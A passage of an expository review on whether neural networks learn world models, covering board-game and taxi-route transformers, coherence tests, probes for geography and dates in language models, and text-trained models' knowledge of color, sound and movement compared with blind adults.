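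The network may also use local rules to compute the board itself. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron, found in earlier work, whose rule is that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. This rule ignores the discs' colors, so it is sometimes wrong and the network needs other rules to correct it. In a comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post about such rules, a reader argues that a collection of them may be close to the best this architecture can do, because updating the board one move at a time would take about 60 layers and the network has eight.

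A network can therefore use local rules and still represent the board. Some rules can compute the board's state and others can use it, which would explain why editing that representation changes the moves the network predicts. But the local rules cast doubt on whether the network's knowledge stays consistent in unusual positions.

### When two routes lead to the same crossing

Probes and edits require access to a network's activations and a guess about what to look for. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests that use only the model's output probabilities.

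They first explain why checking single moves isn't enough. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which each of the seven columns holds 1,000 discs and play continues until the board is full. A model that always gives every column the same probability will choose a legal column in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full. The model has no information about the board, but only a long sequence of moves would reveal that.

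Their alternative comes from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. For a system with finitely many states, the theorem implies that two histories can be treated as the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both.

Suppose two taxis are going to the same destination. One drives north and then east, the other drives east and then north, and both arrive at the same crossing. Any list of turns that is legal for one from there is legal for the other. If a model accepts "north, west, west" after the first route but rejects it after the second, it isn't treating the two routes as leading to the same place.

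A third taxi is waiting one block away. Like the others, it may be able to turn north or east. But some longer list of turns, such as "east, east, north", will be possible from one crossing and end at a river from the other. A model with a coherent map must accept this list only from the crossing where it is possible.

To turn this into a test, let $L(q)$ be the set of legal continuations from state $q$. Let $L_m(s)$ be the set of continuations that the model accepts after history $s$, meaning that it gives every step a probability above 0.01. If histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to the same state, a coherent model satisfies

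$$L_m(s_1) = L_m(s_2)$$

If they lead to different states $q_1$ and $q_2$, the continuations that the model accepts only after $s_1$ should be the ones that are legal only from $q_1$:

$$L_m(s_1) \setminus L_m(s_2) = L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2)$$

Vafa and colleagues call the first test compression and the second distinction. In the compression test, they sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after one history, and the pair of histories passes only if the model also accepts all 30 after the other. If each continuation had an independent 2.3 percent chance of failing, half of all pairs would fail, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the map is wrong. The main score for distinction is recall, the share of truly distinguishing continuations that also distinguish the two histories for the model.

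### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi routes. They generated routes between real pickup and drop-off points on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 crossings and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

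All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100 percent of the next turns they predicted were legal, and a linear probe could decode the current crossing more than 90 percent of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new trips.

The new tests gave different results. The table also includes the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues trained. For the last column, software replaced the network's choice with a random legal one 10 percent of the time, much as a detour changes a driver's route.

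| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid sequences, no detours | Valid sequences, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

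The championship network's compression score of zero is partly an effect of the test. Experts rarely play bad moves, so a network trained on their games gives legal but bad moves a low probability, and the test counts this as rejecting them. The detour failures are harder to attribute to the test, because the network itself produced illegal moves after a few ordinary legal moves had taken the game away from the usual lines of play.

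Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from 6,400 routes generated by the random-walk network. Their program used real streets wherever it could, and added a false street only when the network made an impossible turn. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. As a control, they introduced random errors into correct routes at the same rate, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much more accurate. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". Some of the same researchers later asked a similar question about networks trained on planetary orbits.

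Language models had the same weakness on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about what could follow each set, and its compression score was only 0.21.

### A correct map and a lost taxi

A network can give impossible directions because its map is wrong or because it tracks its position incorrectly. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk network and found mostly errors in tracking position.

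Nearly every crossing had its own pattern of activations. To test whether the network used these patterns, the researchers subtracted the pattern for the taxi's true crossing and added the pattern for another crossing, one move from the destination. In 93 percent of 200 trials, the network then output the turn that leads to the destination from the new crossing. It never output that turn without the edit, and it did so in 8 percent of trials when the added pattern was for a random crossing.

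They also tested whether the network represented streets by adding the pattern for a crossing and then giving the network a turn. For 77 percent of the streets, the pattern for the correct next crossing grew most. The network therefore represents a position and, for most streets, can update it, as a world model in the strong sense requires.

The failures came from overlap between the patterns. The network has to fit more than 4,500 of them into a few hundred dimensions, so activating one partly activates others. Rides typically started 9 moves from their destination in training, but 32 moves away in the test used to reconstruct the map. Late in these long rides, when the destination was still far away, the signal for the true crossing weakened. The pattern for a wrong crossing could then become stronger, and the network chose a turn that was legal at the wrong crossing but not at the taxi's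 real position.

This also explains why the control with random errors produced a better map. Its errors were spread evenly over the routes, while the network's errors were concentrated in long rides and led to particular wrong crossings.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the correct crossing after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The score was still well below 1, so weak position signals probably don't fully explain the low score. Some rides also included illegal turns both with and without the change. But the claim that this network had failed to learn the street map was too strong.

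### Searching for the sequence that breaks a chess model

The error rate on ordinary games is also a poor guide to the worst case. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks and asked whether any was sound, meaning that its top choice is legal after every legal sequence of moves. Nobody can check every sequence, but a single counterexample proves that a network isn't sound.

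To find counterexamples, they wrote programs that play White against a network and make only legal moves. The most effective program picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. They let it play each network from 1,000 different openings.

None of the networks chose legal moves in every position. In ordinary games, the networks trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time. A network that made independent errors on 0.1 percent of its moves would complete 75 moves without an error 93 percent of the time. Yet the program forced an illegal move in 97 percent of games against a network trained on 10 million random games.

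A network trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust, making an illegal move in about 39 percent of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it was good at returning to familiar positions, because it predicts strong moves and not just legal ones. The figure rose to 67 percent when games began with ten random moves by each player, and to 86 percent with thirty each. Many networks also became unreliable once a game went past 150 moves, the longest in their training data, although the rules for moving pieces don't change as a game gets longer.

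*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) summarizes earlier chess studies, which found that probes could decode the pieces and that editing the network's representation of them changed the predicted moves. Balogh and Jelasity found a much weaker connection between the decoded board and the moves. Training a network to report the board as well as predict moves barely improved its ability to predict only legal moves. For the networks with the most training data, most of the illegal moves that one of their programs provoked were illegal even on the board that the probe decoded. These networks often broke the rules even when the decoded board was correct.

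However, the chess study probed only the last layer, and a network may use the board only in earlier layers. In the taxi network, for example, edits to the position worked best at layer 11 of 48. The chess result is therefore weaker evidence that a network doesn't use the board than the Othello edits are that it does.

### Which data and tests separate coherent models from brittle ones

In the Othello and taxi studies, the networks trained on random sequences were more coherent. Random play reaches positions that experts avoid and includes bad moves that are still legal. But the random datasets were also much larger, with more than a hundred synthetic Othello games for every championship game and about thirty random walks for every shortest route.

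The route datasets suggest that variety in the training data matters. The dataset of shortest routes with traffic had over ten times as many sequences as the plain shortest routes and a third as many as the random walks, but the network trained on it did no better on compression or detours than the one trained on plain shortest routes. Yuan and Søgaard's results show that quantity matters too. Their models still made illegal choices 14 to 45 percent of the time after training on 200,000 synthetic games, so random games alone don't produce a reliable model. In chess, more data made the networks harder to defeat whether the games were random or human.

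The training objective has a smaller effect. Next-token prediction directly rewards a network for distinguishing two boards only if their legal next moves differ. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes Othello networks' tendency to group boards by their next moves to this direct part of the training signal. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added a second task, in which the network's current internal state and the next token must be enough to predict its next internal state. On the random-walk taxi data, this raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. It also raised the share of valid routes from 85 to 95 percent in tests where random detours replaced 75 percent of the turns.

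Next-move accuracy can't distinguish the two kinds of model, since all three taxi networks scored nearly 100 percent. Detours, pairs of histories that reach the same state, unfamiliar openings and adversarial opponents can expose a brittle model, but they don't identify the cause. For example, the shortest-route and random-walk networks both did poorly on compression, but Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode 99.6 percent of crossings from the random-walk network and only 13 percent from the shortest-route network. The random-walk network's problem is mostly in tracking its position, while the shortest-route network never learned most of the map.

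## Do language models represent where places are and when people lived?

The taxi networks were trained only on routes through Manhattan. A language model learns about Manhattan from news reports, novels and hotel reviews, most of which never give coordinates. Researchers can't compute what the model should have learned from these texts, as they can for a board game, but they can look up where a place is or when a person died. They can then test whether a probe recovers these facts from the model's activations.

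### A rough map from newspaper text

Simple word statistics capture some geography without a neural network. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) studied the names of 50 large US cities in samples of three to five million words from each of three newspapers. For each newspaper, they measured how similar the contexts of each pair of names were, then used a standard algorithm to place the cities on a plane so that names with similar contexts were close together. One axis of the plane correlated with true longitude (0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper) and the other with latitude (0.32 to 0.44). Twenty-eight students in Memphis did better when they marked the same cities on a nearly blank sheet, with average marks that correlated with the true positions at 0.81 and 0.83.

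Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, which could have produced the effect. So Louwerse and Zwaan also counted how often two city names occurred within five words of each other in a trillion words of web text, and got correlations of 0.36 and 0.32. Text statistics like these give only relative positions, because a map with north and south swapped would fit them equally well. A probe doesn't have this problem, because the researcher trains it on true coordinates.

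### Coordinates and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained such probes on Llama-2, a family of text-trained models from Meta. The model read a name such as "Caspian Sea", and they saved its activations at the last token. They then fitted a linear probe on most of the names and tested it on the rest. Their measure of accuracy was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

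where $y_i$ is the true value for item $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1. Always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

| Names | Number | The probe predicts | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | coordinates | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | coordinates | 0.80 | 0.86 |
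| Places in New York City | 19,838 | coordinates | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Nonlinear probes were barely more accurate than linear ones. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off, so the information isn't simply present in the name's tokens. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

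Gurnee and Tegmark also described how that conclusion could be wrong. The model might represent only which country each place is in, not where the countries are, and the probe could learn the countries' positions from its training labels. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Chance would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out a place's country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, because features for regions larger than a country could have the same effect.

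### The same probes without a language model

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the tests on places and historical figures with static word embeddings. A static embedding is one fixed list of numbers per word, computed from which words occur near it in a large body of text. For "Caspian Sea", he averaged the lists for "Caspian" and "Sea", so no network processed the name. Probes on these averages explained about half of the variance, with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

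To see what such a probe could use, he looked for the words whose embeddings were most similar to those of place names farther east or west. British spellings such as "organising" were more similar to the names of eastern places, and the names of American universities were more similar to those of western ones. Together, these words narrow down what part of the world a place is in, though none of them contains a coordinate.

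Averaging has a handicap, since it gives the word "Georgia" a single list for both the country and the US state. Barenholtz therefore also tested embeddings with one list per Wikipedia article, computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it shares links with. These entity vectors are still static, but people have already distinguished the two Georgias. The table compares them with Llama-2-7B and the older, smaller Pythia-2.8B. In cells with two numbers, the first is for latitude and the second for longitude.

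| Representation | R², places | Order within countries (r) | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Static entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
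| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Measured by R², the entity vectors do about as well as Llama-2-7B on year of death and match Pythia on places. Pythia's median error on places is half as large, however. R² squares each error, so a few places put on the wrong continent count for more than many small misses. Since Pythia is usually much closer, it must also make more very large errors to end up with the same R². Llama-2-7B is clearly better than the entity vectors on places by both measures. Its median error is about the distance from London to Zurich, while theirs is about the distance from London to Moscow.

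The entity vectors also have an unfair advantage, because each one stands for a known place or person, while a language model has to infer the referent from the name alone. Barenholtz uses them only to show that fixed word associations can account for most of the probe's accuracy once the referent is known.

### How much comes from knowing the country

Llama-2-7B's R² of 0.89 does not by itself show detailed geographical knowledge, because a probe can score higher without any information about where in a country a place lies. Barenholtz also scored a rule that takes each place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's places. The rule gives Lille and Marseille the same position, yet it reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, because most of the variation in the data is between countries.

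The within-country correlation measures how well predictions distinguish places in the same country, which R² misses. It is the correlation between the true and predicted coordinates after subtracting the country's average from each. Predicting location from the country alone scores zero, while Llama-2-7B scores 0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude. Historical figures show the same pattern. Knowing only the century of death gives an R² that rounds to 1.00, but no representation orders people within a century with a correlation above 0.14. This low correlation is unsurprising because even Llama-2-7B's predictions are off by more than 84 years half of the time.

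But these low correlations understate what the activations contain. Getting Lille and Marseille in the right order barely reduces the error of a probe trained on the whole world. When Barenholtz removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a place's country could predict and trained a new probe on the rest, the within-country correlations rose from 0.35 and 0.23 to 0.55 and 0.53. After he also removed what static embeddings could predict, they were still 0.46 and 0.39. So the model holds some geographical information finer than the country, and the simple word associations captured by static embeddings account for only part of it.

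The original experiments suggest the same. Probes trained on US places alone had an R² of 0.80 or more, and other probes could date headlines that all came from a single decade. Information about which state a place is in could explain much of the US result, and names in the news could explain the headline result. Barenholtz didn't run the static baseline on either dataset, so it is unclear how much of this finer accuracy requires a language model.

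### Leaving out a continent

Test places chosen at random come from countries the probe was trained on. Barenholtz also left one continent at a time out of training, and predictions from every representation were then worse than guessing the average location. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With the Americas left out, its median error in longitude was 152 degrees.

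If the model had a straight axis for longitude, a linear probe trained on the other continents should have extended it to the Americas. But the probe could fail even if the model had a map, because the model might represent longitude as a circle. Without the Americas, most training places lie between Greenwich and 180 degrees east. The cosine of longitude falls steadily over that half of the circle, so a probe could use it to estimate longitude. New York, at 74 degrees west, has the same cosine as a place at 74 degrees east, so the probe would put it 148 degrees too far east. A probe that guessed a typical Asian or European longitude would make an error of similar size, so the result doesn't show whether the probe used the cosine or guessed. The failure is better evidence against a straight longitude axis than against the model having any map.

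The language models kept a small advantage for dates. When Barenholtz left out a fifth of the historical figures at a time, in order of death year, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and below zero for the static embeddings.

Barenholtz argues that decoding accuracy on new names can't establish that language models have world models, but he doesn't conclude that they lack them. He applies the same baseline to claims about emotion and pain. The largest language model he tested dates from 2023 and has 7 billion parameters, so larger models may do better on a missing continent. His comparisons also can't show whether a model uses the information that a probe decodes.

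### Swapping Texas for California

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probes. One neuron in Llama-2-7B tracked release dates. When they held it at different values, the model predicted different decades to complete sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". Setting one of the "space neurons" to zero made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after a phrase about one of the tallest active volcanoes. These neurons affect the output, but the volcano result doesn't show that the neuron encodes a coordinate, because a neuron that responds to Europe as a region would have the same effect.

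Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a chain of steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by using a memorized association between the two cities, or by first retrieving the state, Texas.

The researchers built a replacement model that imitates much of Haiku's computation with 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognizable concept. After tracing how the features influence one another, they hypothesized that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to make "Austin" likely. They tested this in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left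 the Texas features mostly unchanged.

The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Damage to the network alone is unlikely to have produced the capital of the state whose features they had activated. Swaps also worked with some regions that aren't US states, though these needed a stronger activation.

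The model therefore does use the intermediate step in this case, although a direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributed to the answer. It is harder to say how common such steps are, because Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

The result also concerns only which state a city is in. The same chain would work in a model with no information about whether Texas is east or west of California. A test for a map would have to move the represented position of Dallas a thousand kilometers west and check whether the model's answers about its distance from Los Angeles changed to match. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a version of this test for objects. Shifting the objects' represented positions changed the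 model's answers about their arrangement as intended in 74 percent of 600 cases. Every edit for "above", "below" and "left" succeeded, but only 5 of 100 did for "behind".

### Is longitude a circle?

Someone traveling east from Tokyo eventually reaches New York, although most printed maps put the two near opposite edges. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, asked whether language models represent the way east and west wrap around the globe. They used commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, and needed no access to activations. Their method starts with a few pairs of examples at opposite extremes, such as a far northern and a far southern place. It subtracts one embedding in each pair from the other and adds up the differences to get an axis. It then ranks all other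 places by how closely their embeddings point along that axis.

With two pairs of examples, the ranking ordered about 81 percent of pairs of places correctly by latitude and 90 percent by longitude. One of its errors was to place the Statue of Liberty far from New York, perhaps because the statue has so many replicas.

For the circle, Feuerstein and colleagues divided the world's large cities into three arcs and ranked the cities in each. The arc from Tokyo east to Manhattan crosses the line where longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees. On a flat map with the Pacific at its edges, Los Angeles is farther from Tokyo than New York is, so a straight axis from Tokyo to Manhattan would put American cities in reverse order. In the embeddings, about 92 percent of city pairs on this arc were in the right order, versus 89 percent from Manhattan to Budapest and 73 percent from Budapest to Tokyo.

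This result is evidence against a single flat longitude axis, but three well-ordered arcs don't necessarily form a circle. American West Coast cities may simply share more vocabulary with Japan than East Coast cities do. Feuerstein and colleagues call the result only suggestive and plan to test a circular projection directly.

They found a similar limit for time. An axis built from news articles from the start and end of a period ordered the days in between well, but it didn't extend reliably to earlier or later dates. They think the axis follows the changing news topics of that period, which would also explain why probes do poorly on centuries left out of their training data.

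Circles do appear elsewhere in language models, and word statistics can explain them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the assumption that two words on a scale occur together more or less often depending only on the distance between them:

$$P_{ij} = P_i \, P_j \, C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

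Here $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur together, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies, and $C$ is some function of distance. They proved that embeddings trained on such statistics vary in waves along the scale, with the slowest waves usually strongest. Months wrap around, so the slowest waves place them on a circle, with month $m$ at $(\cos 2\pi m/12, \sin 2\pi m/12)$. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Both shapes appear in static embeddings and in language models. A linear probe can add up the waves to recover a coordinate, which helps explain why static embeddings did so well on places.

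The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months, because words like "ski" and "beach" still connected each month to a season. By the same reasoning, longitude should form a closed loop only if text associates places on opposite sides of the Pacific about as strongly as places equally far apart elsewhere.

The clearest closed shape found so far in models' representations of locations is a sphere for the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, a linear probe could recover positions on a sphere, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees in the best cases. The researchers also tested for a flat chart of the sky and found no sign of one. Storan, Tolias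 and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, recovered a rougher sphere from word co-occurrences in just four astronomy books.

It is unknown what the models use this sphere for. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the weakest sphere, but when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it directly for the objects' coordinates, its answers were accurate to within one degree for more than 70 percent of them. It must therefore have precise knowledge of the sky in some form other than the sphere they were looking for.

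## What do text-trained models know about color, sound, touch and movement?

A text-trained model can learn about color and movement only from what people write about them. Text can give a star's position in two numbers, but it can't show a reader what red looks like or how it feels to kick a ball. People blind from birth also depend on others' descriptions to learn about color, although they can touch, hear and move around.

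### What people blind from birth know about appearance

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) cites studies in which blind adults know, for example, that orange is more like red than like blue. They understand color better than the blind person John Locke imagined, who might learn to say that marigolds are yellow and still believe that "yellow" was a word for their texture.

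Kim and colleagues asked 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by color. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put them in the same pile. The two groups' counts correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only at 0.35 for color. Sighted participants put the polar bear, the sheep and the swan together as white animals, and the pig and the flamingo together as pink ones, but the blind participants' piles did not show these groups.

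Color was also the property that sighted people described most consistently. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known the colors best. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from its kind and its habitat. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not what color it is, because birds come in many colors.

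Two replies questioned this conclusion. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the same 30 animals. For 23 of them, the color that speakers mentioned most often wasn't the typical one. People talk about white elephants because everyone already knows that elephants are gray. Blind people could therefore be learning from descriptions after all, and getting colors wrong because the descriptions are misleading. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, showed that static word embeddings partly predict how both groups sorted the animals, and predict shape much better than color. These embeddings do no explicit reasoning, so some knowledge of appearance is available from word statistics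 alone. Kim and colleagues replied in *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance* (2019).

A text-trained model learns from the same kind of language, so it has the same problem with facts too obvious to mention. But it is trained on more text, including encyclopedias and children's books that do describe elephants as gray.

Nobody writes down how many colors a typical instruction manual has, so an answer has to come from inference or loosely related text. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults to estimate the number of colors of 60 man-made objects. Blind people's estimates correlated with the sighted average at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Blind participants estimated more colors for a fairy tale book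 than for a manual, and one explained that "colors grab a kid's attention". GPT-4's estimates correlated with those of both groups at 0.5.

The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as the book and the manual. GPT-4's estimates of how much the objects in each pair differed correlated with blind people's at 0.60 and with sighted people's at only 0.23. This may be because GPT-4 and blind people both rely on language while sighted people partly remember objects they have seen, but with 30 pairs the correlations are imprecise. Hauptman and colleagues describe GPT-4 as trained only on text, while other researchers count it among the models trained on images.

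Knowing an object's color is also different from using that knowledge. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which blind people gave color less weight than sighted people did when judging how similar objects are, even if they could report that bananas are yellow. Language models show a similar pattern.

### Colors and directions in early models

Some of the first studies of text-trained models were about the relations among color words. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the geometry of these words in language models matches how people perceive the colors, according to Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*. In such a geometry, "red" is closer to "orange" than to "green".

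Such a geometry gives only relative positions, like the map of US cities made from newspaper text, but a few examples can link those positions to actual directions or colors. If a model already represents "left" and "right" as opposites, showing it which way is left also shows it which way is right. Patel and Pavlick studied this kind of learning with directions and colors in 2022 and found that text-trained models could generalize spatial terms from a few examples.

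Colors and directions are favorable cases because each has a simple structure that a few words can cover. Most words for things people see, smell or do aren't part of such a simple system.

### Human and model ratings of 4,442 words

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate words on scales, such as how strongly they experience a flower by smelling it. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four language models to rate about 4,442 English words on the same scales. Seven of the scales came from the Glasgow Norms, which had 829 raters, and covered properties such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a thing is. The other eleven came from the Lancaster Norms, which had 3,500 raters. Six of these covered the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five covered actions with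 the legs, hands, mouth, torso and head.

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. The researchers asked how strongly humans experience something, because asking about the model's own experience produced the reply that it had no body.

The main measure was the rank correlation, which is 1 if people and the model put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The study's 2023 preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, reports a median of 0.64 for GPT-3.5 on the seven general scales and 0.35 on the sensory and motor ones. GPT-4 scored 0.77 and 0.57. The two versions of the study give these figures for individual scales:

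| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Calm or exciting | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Concrete or abstract | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Easy or hard to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced by seeing | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced through action of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of the 28 comparisons on general scales (four models on seven scales), but in only 4 of the 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of the 20 for actions.

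They then combined the scales within each domain to compute the distances between words for each person and model, and correlated the models' distances with people's. "Pasta" should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses", even though pasta and roses both have a smell. For the OpenAI models, the correlation was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for the senses than for the general scales, but 0.20 to 0.22 lower for actions. The Google models did about equally badly on the senses and on actions. The finding that models know least about movement therefore rests mainly on the OpenAI models.

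Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for it. People may write less about how they move than about what they see, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The ratings can't distinguish between them.

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales related to vision. How closely a scale was related to seeing, according to the human ratings, explained 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Scores for touch also improved, perhaps because many things people can touch are also visible. But OpenAI has published little about how GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5, so other changes in training could have contributed. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-trained model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which suggests that images aren't the only way to get such scores.

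These ratings measure whether a model knows, for example, that people experience roses by smelling them, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that it knows what roses smell like. A low score is also hard to interpret, because a model might know a good deal about roses but use the rating scale differently from people.

### Does the model lack the knowledge or fail to use it?

One way to find out is to teach a model how people use the scale. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) did this by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of 2,358 English words. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialized dataset. On a separate set of 1,572 words, the correlation between the model's distances and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version fine-tuned on Dutch ratings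 reached 0.58 on the English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but that version's correlation for actions also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

A few thousand ratings contain no information about most of the words in the test, so to rate a new word well, the model must have used something it already knew about that word. The original GPT-4o-mini's ratings for seeing had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, but the model accepts images and can describe what is in them, so it very likely knows which words name visible things.

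But the improvement depended on the form of the training. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a third version on sensory information in a question-and-answer format, and it did no better than the original model on 5 of the 11 scales. For touch, it improved from 0.32 to 0.53, while the version trained on English ratings reached 0.83. Wu and colleagues describe successful fine-tuning as reorganizing the model's representations. However, outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o-mini's activations, and the poor transfer between formats suggests that much of what the model learned was how to do one task.

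Researchers can avoid rating scales by using a model's activations. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the text-trained Llama 3 written descriptions of objects and used its activations to predict which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for static word embeddings and 33 percent for guessing. No method could reach 100 percent, because people don't always agree on these choices. The result suggests that the model's activations capture some of what people notice in pictures, though people may also choose by category, for instance by rejecting the one object that isn't food.

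Wang and colleagues tried to bring out sensory knowledge with a single word in the prompt. They gave text-trained Qwen3 models captions of images and sounds, and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. They averaged each model's activations over the 128-token continuation it wrote, then checked whether captions with similar activations belonged to images that a vision model also represents as similar. They did the same for sounds with an audio model.

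Instructing the text-trained model to "see" a caption increased its match with the vision model and reduced its match with the audio model. "Hear" had the opposite effect. For example, one caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a fried rice dish. Without an instruction, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the most similar captions included ones about a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural center in South Korea. When told to see it, the model described rice, omelette and sauce, and the most similar captions were about other food.

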